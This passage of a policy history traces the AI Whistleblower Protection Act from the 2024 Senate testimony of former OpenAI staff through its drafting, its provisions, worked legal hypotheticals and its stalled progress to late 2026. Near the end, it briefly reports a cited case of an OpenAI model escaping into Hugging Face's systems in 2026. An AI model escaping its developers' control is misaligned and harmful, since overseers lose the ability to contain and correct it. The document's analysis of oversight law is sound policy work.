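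Hawley was more interested in whether Altman had been honest. He read out Altman's earlier testimony to the subcommittee that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" before releasing any new system, and asked Toner if that was accurate. She said the description could be accurate, but the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said that depended on how fast its research advanced. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

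At the hearing, which was arranged to learn what insiders knew, former OpenAI director Toner said she could answer Hawley only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. Blumenthal acknowledged the same limits.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was the senator most sceptical of new rules. He asked what good licensing would do and why existing liability law was not adequate. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, wondered whether the government had enough expertise to regulate the industry. An agency that received whistleblowers' reports would also need that expertise.

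OpenAI had no representative on the panel to answer Saunders. He anticipated part of its reply, saying, "OpenAI will say that they are improving." OpenAI's statements that summer about GPT-4o's tests and the US AI Safety Institute do not address his account of security before February 2024.

The witnesses also disagreed about the danger. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" because it did not specify what tasks the systems were for. Harris thought the date of AGI's arrival might not matter to lawmakers, since people worried about extinction wanted nearly the same policies as people worried about election fraud. Mitchell had asked for whistleblower protection without accepting Saunders's forecast, and the case for that protection did not depend on the forecast.

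### The later sponsors of the 2025 bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months after the September hearing, with five cosponsors. *Oversight of AI* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of an April 2024 hearing on election deepfakes, lists the members of the committee and subcommittee that spring. Together with the transcript of the September hearing, it shows which of the bill's sponsors sat on each.

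| Sponsor | Seat in 2024 | Recorded part in the September hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley | Full committee only | None |
| Josh Hawley | Subcommittee (ranking member) | Questioned Toner on OpenAI's safety work and on China; presided for part of the hearing |
| Marsha Blackburn | Subcommittee | Asked about privacy and about AI systems that act on their own |
| Amy Klobuchar | Subcommittee | Asked about journalism and election deepfakes |
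| Chris Coons | Subcommittee | None |
| Brian Schatz | Neither | None |

Five of the six sponsors sat on the committee, and three of them questioned the witnesses. Hawley was present for the opening statements, in which Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for whistleblower protection. Blackburn spoke just before Blumenthal raised the subject, but after that the transcript records no senator speaking except Blumenthal, who was not one of the six. The later sponsors may all have been out of the room when Saunders described the exit agreement in reply to Blumenthal, although they or their staff could have read his answer afterwards.

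Grassley and Schatz knew about OpenAI's contracts before the hearing, since both had written to Altman about them that summer. The other four had been working together on AI since before the controversy began. At the April hearing, a month before Vox's first story, Blumenthal praised two bipartisan bills, one by Klobuchar and Hawley against deceptive political deepfakes and one by Coons and Blackburn on the copying of people's voices and likenesses. Given that record, the four might well have joined a bipartisan AI bill from Grassley even if Saunders had never testified.

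## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, read against the complaints of 2024

Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2024, two months after the former laboratory staff testified. The Gazette's *Capitol Notebook* (2025) reported on 3 January that Grassley would return as chairman of the Judiciary Committee. The committee announced in *Grassley Resumes Judiciary Committee Chairmanship* that he had taken up the post after the Senate approved its new committee leaders. Grassley was in the minority when he questioned Altman in August 2024, but as chairman he could decide what the committee investigated and whom it heard.

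Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but chairing the Judiciary Committee did not give him control of it. The bill sets rules for employers, so the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican.

### What is public about the drafting

Very little is public about how the bill was written. In their statements, the sponsors did not say when they began work on it, who suggested the wording, or whether OpenAI or any other AI company had commented on a draft. The copy Grassley posted has a file number, BON25290, next to the initials of the Senate's legislative counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for senators. The 25 probably stands for the year, which would mean the lawyers opened the file in 2025, after the hearing, although Grassley's staff could have been discussing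 the idea for months by then.

Senator Chuck Grassley hinted at where the idea for the bill came from in an interview with A Starting Point, a website where politicians explain their views. He said AI whistleblowers had "come to me and say that things aren't right". The excerpts his office published do not identify them or their employers. They may have included Kohn's clients, who had complained to the SEC about OpenAI, since Grassley had obtained Kohn's letter, but neither man has confirmed this in the published material.

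Advocates had been asking for such a bill for about a year, according to *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* (Schweller, 2025). One of them was the National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn chairs. On 9 May, six days before the bill's introduction, *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (Luskin, 2025), published in the National Law Review, listed seven elements that a bill should contain. The National Whistleblower Center's *Call for the Passage of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* identifies Luskin as an analyst at Kohn's law firm.

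Grassley's bill contains most of what Luskin asked for, including jury trials, protection for former employees and contractors, and a ban on contracts that waive whistleblowers' rights. It lacks anonymous reporting inside companies and a clause preserving claims under other laws, two of the seven elements on her list. Luskin took that list from existing statutes that Grassley's staff knew well, in particular a law protecting people who report tax violations, so the overlap does not show that Kohn's firm influenced the text.

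At least one AI bill before Grassley's also protected whistleblowers. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had included some protections against retaliation in his AI Civil Rights Act in the autumn of 2024. That bill never got out of committee.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). His five cosponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri. On the same day, two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The House bill has the same definitions and protections as the Senate bill, and went to the House Committee on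 Education and Workforce (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

Obernolte was an unexpected ally for people who wanted more oversight of AI companies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe him as the driving force behind a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a budget bill containing that proposal on 22 May, as Luskin notes, one week after he introduced the whistleblower bill. A legislator who opposes most rules for AI can still support a ban on retaliation, because it doesn't require a company to test a model, obtain a licence or delay a product.

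The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Grassley said that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up", and that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. Press Herald had reported a similar view in August 2024 from policymakers, who said they could not write effective AI policy without help from insiders. Coons was concerned about "how much more tech companies know about the risks and harms of their products" than regulators and the public do, an argument similar to that of the Right to Warn letter. Obernolte called protecting people who report security weaknesses "a matter of national security". Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Lieu gave no reasons in the joint announcement.

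The sponsors mostly spoke of AI companies in general. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office blamed "AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" for discouraging disclosures to the government. It named OpenAI only in a closing line of background that mentions Grassley's letter to Altman. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, does not mention OpenAI. It connects the bill to Coons's earlier work on making social media platforms share data with researchers. Grassley also did not name OpenAI in the published excerpts from his interview.

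Senator Grassley's office also became more cautious about the facts. In May it wrote as if AI companies in general used restrictive agreements. When it published the interview it referred to "some AI companies", and later in June it wrote of their "alleged use" of such agreements. The more cautious wording fit the evidence better, because OpenAI's exit agreement was public and Anthropic had acknowledged using nondisparagement clauses, but much less was known about other companies.

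People involved in the events of 2024 drew a more direct connection. Schweller reported that on the day the bill was introduced, Kohn called the Right to Warn signatories "the heart and soul of accountability". *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, a page about the bill by his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, names the Right to Warn letter, followed by the SEC complaint, as what sparked it. Kohn knew the events well, but his firm represented the people who complained, so it had an interest in telling the story this way.

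### How the bill answers the complaints

The table sets the main complaints of 2024 beside the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| Complaint in 2024 | What the 2025 bill would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| The law protected people who reported illegal conduct but not people who reported danger | Staff could report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" | Warnings about vague or distant dangers |
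| OpenAI could cancel a former employee's vested units or exclude her from share sales | A company could do neither to punish a protected report | Losses for refusing to sign an exit agreement, or for public criticism |
| Nondisparagement and secrecy clauses discouraged staff from going to the authorities | No contract could waive the right to make a protected report | The clauses themselves, as they apply to the press and the public |
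| Staff allegedly needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal agencies | Staff could report without consent | No penalty for putting the demand in a contract |
| Weak security allegedly left OpenAI's models open to theft | Staff could report security lapses | No duty to improve security |
| Departing staff gave up any whistleblower award | Nothing | No award for reports about AI |
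| Staff had no anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Nothing | Companies could choose whether to provide one |

### Danger without a broken law

The Right to Warn signatories had objected that whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. The bill addresses this by defining an "AI violation" to include "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee needs only a reasonable belief in the danger, not proof of it.

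Under this definition, the engineer who found that her company's new model gave real help to someone planning an attack on a water system would have protection if her managers insisted on releasing it. She could report the problem to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or her own supervisor.

Before the bill appeared, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Bullock and Arnold work, had recommended almost the same threshold. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the phrase appears in both the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and an Illinois law that covers private employees in every industry. LawAI compared this threshold with the one in SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature. That draft covered a danger only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people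 or cause at least $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm occurred in one of four ways, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives would probably have fallen outside it. An employee who reported that model would have a good case under Grassley's bill, which has no minimum number of victims and no list of weapons.

However, the federal bill is narrower than the 1989 Act in one respect, because an AI employee would have to disclose a *failure to respond appropriately* to a danger, whereas a federal employee can disclose the danger itself. Suppose the engineer finds the problem and tells her manager at once. On a strict reading, she has reported no violation, because nobody has had time to respond. If the manager fires her that afternoon for reporting it, she would have to argue that the company had already failed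 by building the model without safeguards, or that firing her was itself the failure. A court would probably try to avoid this odd result, but Congress could prevent it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Bullock and Arnold expect that employees who report "highly speculative future harms" would probably have no protection. This would exclude some of what Saunders told the Senate, such as his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which described a substantial danger but not a specific one. Bullock and Arnold accept the limit because a very broad law might let disgruntled employees take valuable secrets. The limit also keeps an ordinary disagreement about the future of AI from becoming a legal dispute.

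Hurried safety tests, like those of GPT-4o, are harder to fit under the Act's definition. An employee who objected to them might not have known of any particular danger, since the tests were meant to find any. Luskin argued that the definition should also include failures to follow a company's own safety and security rules, and gave these tests as an example.

Her change would also cover Hilton's hypothetical of a broken testing commitment. But companies might respond by writing vaguer safety rules, because a company with detailed rules would give its staff more grounds for protected complaints than a company with none.

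The bill defines security weaknesses separately, and an employee who reports one does not have to show a danger to the public or a breach of the law. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be close to the state of the art at the time of the lapse, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Of the 2024 complaints, Saunders's charge that OpenAI's security was weak matches the bill's language most closely.

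Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI fired him over a memo on poor security, would have had a stronger case under the bill than under the law of the time. But he sent the memo to the board, which the bill may not cover. The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor or to "another individual working for the employer" who has authority to act. An outside director of a nonprofit that controls the employer may not count as working for the employer. This ambiguity is important because the Right to Warn signatories had wanted boards to be among the first to hear employees' concerns.

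The other half of the definition of an AI violation covers any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. An OpenAI employee who reported that the company's contracts violated the SEC's Rule 21F-17 could argue that the company had broken a federal rule while developing AI. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would protect her even if she told only her supervisor, and unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it does not depend on whether the company's shares are publicly traded. Breaches of state law do not count unless they also involve a danger or a security lapse.

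The bill also covers far more than companies like OpenAI, since it applies to anyone in commerce who pays employees or contractors for work. A hospital that ignored deaths caused by its diagnostic software could be liable if it punished a nurse for reporting them. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned companies that merely use AI to expect complaints about biased algorithms and inadequate safeguards. But an unpaid adviser who tests a model might have no protection, because the bill requires that the employer pay the person. LawAI had recommended covering unpaid advisers because outside testers are well placed to notice new risks.

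### What would happen to the contracts

The bill forbids employers from discriminating against someone in "the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment" because they made a protected report. The word "post-employment" matters most for OpenAI's former staff. Sarbanes-Oxley mentions only the terms of employment, so an employer could argue that it does not cover a share sale held two years after someone resigned. The 2025 bill would make it much harder to argue that canceling a former employee's units was outside the law.

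The other important provision would stop employees from giving up the bill's "rights and remedies" in any contract, including an agreement to go to arbitration first. The release and arbitration clause in OpenAI's exit agreement would therefore not prevent a former employee from bringing a retaliation claim under the bill.

Grassley said in his interview that NDAs violate free speech and help to cover up wrongdoing, but also that the legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality". Fisher Phillips told employers that the bill would "override" NDAs. Both descriptions of the bill are partly right. A company could still enforce an NDA against an engineer who took its training methods to a competitor, but it could not use the same NDA to punish her for making a protected report to a regulator.

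LawAI had described two ways to deal with such agreements. Congress could prohibit companies from using contracts that discourage whistleblowing, as the SEC already does for reports of securities violations, or it could allow the contracts but declare that they do not bind whistleblowers. LawAI thought the second approach would be less controversial and offered Sarbanes-Oxley's wording as a model. Grassley's bill follows that wording closely.

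The drawback of this choice is that a clause can frighten an employee even if no court would enforce it. Under the bill, OpenAI would have faced no penalty for asking staff to sign its exit agreement, provided that it never punished anyone for a protected report. Rule 21F-17 is stricter, since a company can violate it just by having staff sign such a contract. The bill's waiver clause would help only employees who knew about the bill and trusted it, so Bullock and Arnold are too generous when they write that it "clearly resolves the NDA issue". A company could still hand a departing engineer a contract that appeared to forbid her to contact Congress.

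Trade secret law could also leave a whistleblower unprotected. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity only for reports of suspected violations of law, and Grassley's bill does not extend that immunity to reports of danger. If the engineer sent a senator a description of the model's design to show why it was dangerous, and no law forbade the danger, the company could argue that she had disclosed a trade secret unlawfully and so had no protection.

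She could reasonably reply that Congress would have little reason to protect reports about dangerous technology if employees could not explain the technology, and that the waiver clause shows Congress wanted these reports to reach the government despite confidentiality terms. But trade-secret law applies whether or not she has signed a contract, so the waiver clause does not settle the question. Congress could settle it by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to protected reports of danger. Until then, a careful lawyer would advise her to describe the danger with as little technical detail as possible.

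### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not protect statements to journalists, watchdog groups or the public. It therefore has no equivalent of two of the Right to Warn letter's four principles, on open criticism and on going public after other routes have failed. The omission makes the bill easier for companies to accept, and it avoids Achiam's objection that safety staff should not decide for themselves when to publish a laboratory's secrets. But it also leaves employees dependent on officials, since the bill does not protect an employee who goes public after an agency fails to act on her warning.

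The bill offers a partial way around this limit because it protects information given to "any committee of Congress", and committees can hold public hearings. Saunders told the Senate at a public hearing in September 2024 that OpenAI's models had been vulnerable to theft. Under the bill, OpenAI could not have punished him for that testimony, although it could have punished him for telling TIME the same thing. But employees cannot arrange hearings themselves, and Congress invites very few witnesses.

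The bill does not require companies to provide an anonymous channel, and it names no government office to receive reports, although Saunders and Mitchell had both asked the Senate for a place to take them. LawAI also recommended a hotline or designated office, and suggested that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could run it if the government kept the Biden administration's reporting requirements. A single office could learn to handle trade secrets safely and would know more about AI than most agencies an employee might otherwise approach.

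Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an engineer would have to choose a recipient from the bill's list, and she could lose the protection if she chose wrongly. The list includes "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". The US AI Safety Institute had the expertise to test models but did not regulate anyone, so a report to it might not have counted. A letter to a member of Congress would be safer.

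The bill also offers no financial awards. By June 2025, the SEC's whistleblower programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates awards only when it also sets standards for a whole industry, which it had not done for AI. The connection is partly practical, because the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. If an AI company ignores a danger without breaking any law, there is no penalty from which to pay an award.

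### A departing employee with $1.7 million in units

The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so no court has interpreted it. The three cases below are based on a reading of its text and assume that Congress enacted it before the engineer left her company. Her exit papers match those OpenAI used in early 2024, and her vested units are worth $1.7 million, the value Kokotajlo gave for his.

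An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court, where either side could request a jury trial. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages including legal costs, and "any other appropriate remedy". These procedures come from older labour statutes, mainly the airline whistleblower law of 2000, which also supplies the burden of proof in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

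The engineer signs the exit agreement and keeps her units. A month later, she writes to a senator that her former managers ignored tests showing that a new model could help someone attack a water system. The company calls the letter disparaging and cancels her units.

The bill would help her most in this case. She is a former employee, a senator is on the list of recipients, and she reasonably believes that the company failed to deal with a specific danger. The words "post-employment" cover the cancellation, which punishes her after she has left. She can bring the claim despite the release she signed. The company might object that a separate holding company cancelled the units, as could have happened at OpenAI. This objection would probably fail, because the bill forbids an employer to retaliate "directly or indirectly" and defines "employer" to include agents.

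Her remedy is less certain. She resigned, so she may not want her job back and has lost no salary. The bill does not define back pay, but if her units count, she could receive twice their value, or $3.4 million, plus interest. She could argue that they count because the company gave them to her in return for work, and Lessig has argued that California treats vested options as wages. But back pay usually means what a worker would have earned without the retaliation, and the units were property she had already earned before she left.

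If the units are not back pay, she could seek their value as compensatory damages, which would be $1.7 million without doubling. She could also ask for the units themselves under the provision for other appropriate remedies. The units might be worth more or less than $1.7 million by the time she won, since the value of a private AI company can change greatly in a year.

Her loss would be harder to value if OpenAI excluded her from share sales. Under the $2 million limit that OpenAI had set for former employees, she could have sold everything. If the company keeps her out of a sale but does not cancel her units, she loses only the chance to sell at that time. If the price has halved by the next sale, her units are worth $850,000, and she could claim the other $850,000 as damages. If the price has risen, she may have lost nothing that a court can measure, and would mainly need an order requiring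 the company to admit her to future sales.

**She now gives the same account to a newspaper and contacts nobody in government.** The company cancels the units, and she has no claim under the bill, because a newspaper is not on the list of recipients. The truth of her account and the public's need to hear it make no difference. If she revealed confidential test results, the company could also sue her for breaching her NDA. If she criticised only what the company had already published, she would have broken only the nondisparagement clause, but the bill still would not help her.

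She might do both, writing to a senator in March and speaking to a newspaper in April. If the company cancelled her units in May and said it did so because of the interview, she would have to show that her letter to the senator contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have cancelled the units anyway. An internal message complaining about the senator would help her a great deal. But the company would have a strong defence if it had always cancelled the units of people who criticised it in the press, so a lawyer would probably advise her not to give the interview.

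In the last case, the engineer has reported nothing to anyone. She refuses to sign the exit agreement because she wants to be free to criticise the company later, and after 60 days the company cancels her units under its usual rule.

The bill would do almost nothing for her. It bars retaliation only for reporting, testifying or helping with an investigation, not for refusing to sign a contract. The waiver clause would not return her units, since it protects only the rights that the bill creates. Under that clause, however, she could have signed, kept the $1.7 million and still gone to Congress.

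This would be an improvement for some employees. An engineer who wants only the right to warn the government would no longer have to give up her units to keep it. But she would have to know about the Act's waiver clause, which her exit agreement would probably not mention.

If she had reported the danger to her manager before resigning, however, she could claim that the company cancelled her units because of the report. The company would reply that it cancels the units of everyone who refuses to sign. If that were true, the company would probably win, so a company could protect itself by applying a harsh rule consistently.

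The third case is very close to Kokotajlo's. Sayidali and colleagues begin their argument for federal legislation with his choice between keeping his equity and being free to warn the public, and write that the law offered him "scant protection". Grassley's bill as introduced would not have changed that choice, because Kokotajlo wanted to be free to speak in public. To help him, Congress would have had to forbid employers from making earned pay depend on a promise not to criticise them, which the bill does not do.

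## What became of the bill, June 2025 to December 2026

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to the HELP Committee on 15 May 2025, the day he introduced it. As of June 2026 the Senate had taken no further action, so the committee had neither approved nor rejected the bill. A committee chairman decides which bills his members vote on and does not have to explain why he passes one over. Most bills get no further than referral, so the delay does not show that the chairman, Bill Cassidy, opposed Grassley's.

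### The letter to Cassidy

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to Chuck Grassley's office. They included the National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn chairs, and other whistleblower organisations such as the Government Accountability Project. Groups that work on AI safety, privacy, labour rights, consumer protection and young people's use of technology also signed, but no AI company did.

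The groups argued that insiders had usually warned about the technology they were building before regulators did, and that these warnings were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". The Right to Warn signatories had made the same argument a year earlier when they asked companies for voluntary promises, but it was now being used to ask Congress for a law. The groups also cited insiders from outside AI laboratories, including former staff who had revealed data on how digital products harm young people.

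Grassley's office recalled in its announcement of the groups' letter that more than a dozen current and former employees had said in June 2024 that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept them from raising legitimate safety concerns. This description goes a little further than the Right to Warn letter, since at least one signatory, Neel Nanda, had said he had nothing to warn about. The announcement ended by mentioning Grassley's 2024 letter to Altman. OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity had caused most of the outrage in May 2024, but the announcement did not mention it.

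The American Prospect wrote about the same events more pointedly in a later article. It cited Grassley's letter to Altman and quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It also described the employees' public message as a warning that OpenAI had failed to regulate itself, though the signatories had addressed the whole industry.

### An amendment to the defence bill

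In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a route that did not depend on Cassidy by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defence policy. Congress passes one every year, so senators often try to attach proposals stalled elsewhere. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

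The Senate did not debate the defence bill that summer. On 14 July a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, opposed it because of President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the amount of money in the bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This dispute, which was unrelated to AI companies, also held up the bipartisan whistleblower proposal.

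The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Its programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities covered only the Defense Department, so it would not have helped an engineer at OpenAI. Even if the Senate had adopted the amendment, negotiators from both chambers would have had to keep it in the final text.

In November 2026, members of Congress were still pressing to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment was still under discussion by then.

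### The attempt at unanimous consent

According to a Legal 500 article published on 5 November 2026, Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, before Congress went into recess. The Senate can pass a bill this way without a recorded vote if no senator objects. No Senate record or news report has surfaced to confirm the attempt.

The article includes no information on whether anyone objected. The bill was still pending in November, according to the article, so the attempt, if Grassley made it, did not succeed. If he made the request on the Senate floor, the official record would include the name of anyone who objected. But party leaders usually ask senators' offices privately beforehand whether anyone would object. If someone says yes, the sponsor often drops the request, and the public may never learn who stopped the bill or why.

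Another difficulty for Grassley was that his bill had not left committee. The Congressional Record shows Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, seeking unanimous consent for a different whistleblower bill, which covered contractors. That bill was already on the Senate's calendar and ready for the floor. Grassley would also have needed consent to take his bill from the HELP Committee, and even a senator with no view on AI whistleblowers could have refused it to protect the committee's authority.

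*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that Senator John Kennedy also planned to use unanimous consent to get around the crowded calendar. His bill would require companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. Kennedy had been the senator most sceptical of new rules at the September 2024 hearing. He told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible", and that it probably would be in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress too. By the end of the month, Senate talks on a broader AI safety bill had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the elections.

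Even if the Senate had passed Grassley's bill in late September, the House could not have taken it up until November. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that lasted until after the elections.

### Objections and replies

Most objections on record are to AI legislation in general. On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should not rush such legislation. The next day Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

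Neither objection is strong against this bill. Grassley had introduced it sixteen months before Johnson spoke, and its central phrase, "substantial and specific danger", has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. As for Trump's point, the bill would not stop a company from training or selling a model. It would cost a company that never punished a whistleblower little beyond legal advice and the occasional unfounded claim.

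AI companies lobbying against such laws have reportedly made a more serious argument about trade secrets. Grassley answered that the bill leaves confidentiality agreements in place, and it protects only reports to officials and people inside the company. But those officials include every member of Congress, and a company could reasonably doubt that all their offices can safely store the design of an advanced model. A single designated office, of the kind LawAI recommended, would reduce this worry.

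### The argument of August 2026

On 20 August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues published a paper arguing that Congress should improve the bill before passing it. They began with Kokotajlo's case, then discussed the Right to Warn letter. Their argument relied more on the events of 2024 than any other argument made for the bill in 2026.

They argue that whistleblower law works when legislators fit it to how a particular industry silences its insiders. In finance, Congress did this only after disasters, with Sarbanes-Oxley and then Dodd-Frank, and the SEC wrote rules against the contracts companies used to buy silence only after that. They say legislators already have "ample evidence" of how AI companies suppress reports, so Congress can write the rules before a disaster.

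This is a good use of the OpenAI controversy because the exit papers show in detail how one company discouraged former staff from speaking. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, whose contracts are much less public.

Sayidali and colleagues called Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals, mainly because it protects reports of danger as well as reports of illegal conduct. They cited the escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 to show why this matters. They also praised the defence amendment for covering contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

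Their other example is a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know which account is true. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers who see one learn to keep quiet.

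Under the bill, an employee in her position would need to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and an interval of a few weeks between the two would help her do so. The burden of proof would then shift to OpenAI. It might be harder for her to show that the bill covered her report, because an objection to a product launch counts only if it concerns a specific danger, a security weakness or a breach of federal law.

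Despite their praise, Sayidali and colleagues concluded that the proposals did not yet deal with all the pressures on AI insiders. They thought Congress could fill the gaps with tools it had already used in other whistleblower laws.

An equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17 would fill an obvious gap in Grassley's bill, which has no penalty for giving workers a contract that appears to forbid whistleblowing. Suppose a company gave 200 departing engineers a contract that appeared to forbid them to contact Congress. Under a rule like the SEC's, a regulator could fine the company for the contracts and make it write to all 200 engineers explaining their rights, which would help those who had never heard of the bill.

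Awards are another possibility, though harder to add. Legal 500 notes that an AI whistleblower might already receive money under the False Claims Act if her report helped the government recover funds. That could happen if a company sold an agency a product that lacked the AI abilities the company had claimed. The Act would not help an engineer who reported a dangerous model that the company had described honestly.

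Neither change would protect an employee who, like Kokotajlo, wanted to be free to warn the public directly.

The Legal 500 article argues for the bill without mentioning OpenAI, Kokotajlo or the Right to Warn letter. As an example of harm, it cites chatbots that encourage users' delusions. By late 2026, then, some of the bill's supporters could argue for it without referring to the controversy.

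### California's law

California enacted its own whistleblower protection while the federal bill was still in committee. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for protection than Grassley's bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law protects a safety disclosure only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that a model could help someone poison a town's water would have a good case. She probably would not if she reported that it gave dangerous medical advice to a handful of patients, although the federal bill might cover her.

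The draft that LawAI examined in 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 people, so the legislature widened the protection in that respect. The criticism that late amendments narrowed the law is about whom it covers. The final version protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. A product engineer who came across the water-system problem by accident might therefore not be protected, even though her information was just as useful.

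In other ways, SB 53 comes closer than the federal bill to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. It forbids companies from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting these dangers to the authorities, whereas the federal bill only makes such terms unenforceable. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Unlike the channel the signatories had asked for, this one does not reach a regulator or independent experts, but the federal bill requires no channel at all.

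SB 53 also helps the employee in Jacob Hilton's hypothetical, who notices that OpenAI has broken its own commitment to test a model. The largest developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so she could report a breach of state law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any job who make such reports. The new requirement reduced the need for a separate whistleblower protection, as Toner's Senate testimony had implied such rules would.

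In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature treats whistleblower protection as one way to make AI companies more transparent. The findings do not mention OpenAI's exit agreements.

### The House draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had introduced the House version of Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, and in August 2024 Trahan and Warren had questioned Altman about the allegations in Kohn's letter to the SEC.

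Whistleblower protection was a small part of their draft. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft also contained protections for whistleblowers, but rated Grassley's bill higher.

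The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models, which drew criticism from civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's law, SB 53, includes whistleblower protections written specifically for AI staff. These would be at greater risk than Section 1102.5, which would probably survive because it applies to every industry. Employees in California could therefore lose some protection unless Congress replaced the SB 53 provisions with ones at least as strong.

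The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had stayed a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it. The House Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four other cosponsors. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while the House version of Grassley's bill stayed with the Education and Workforce Committee.

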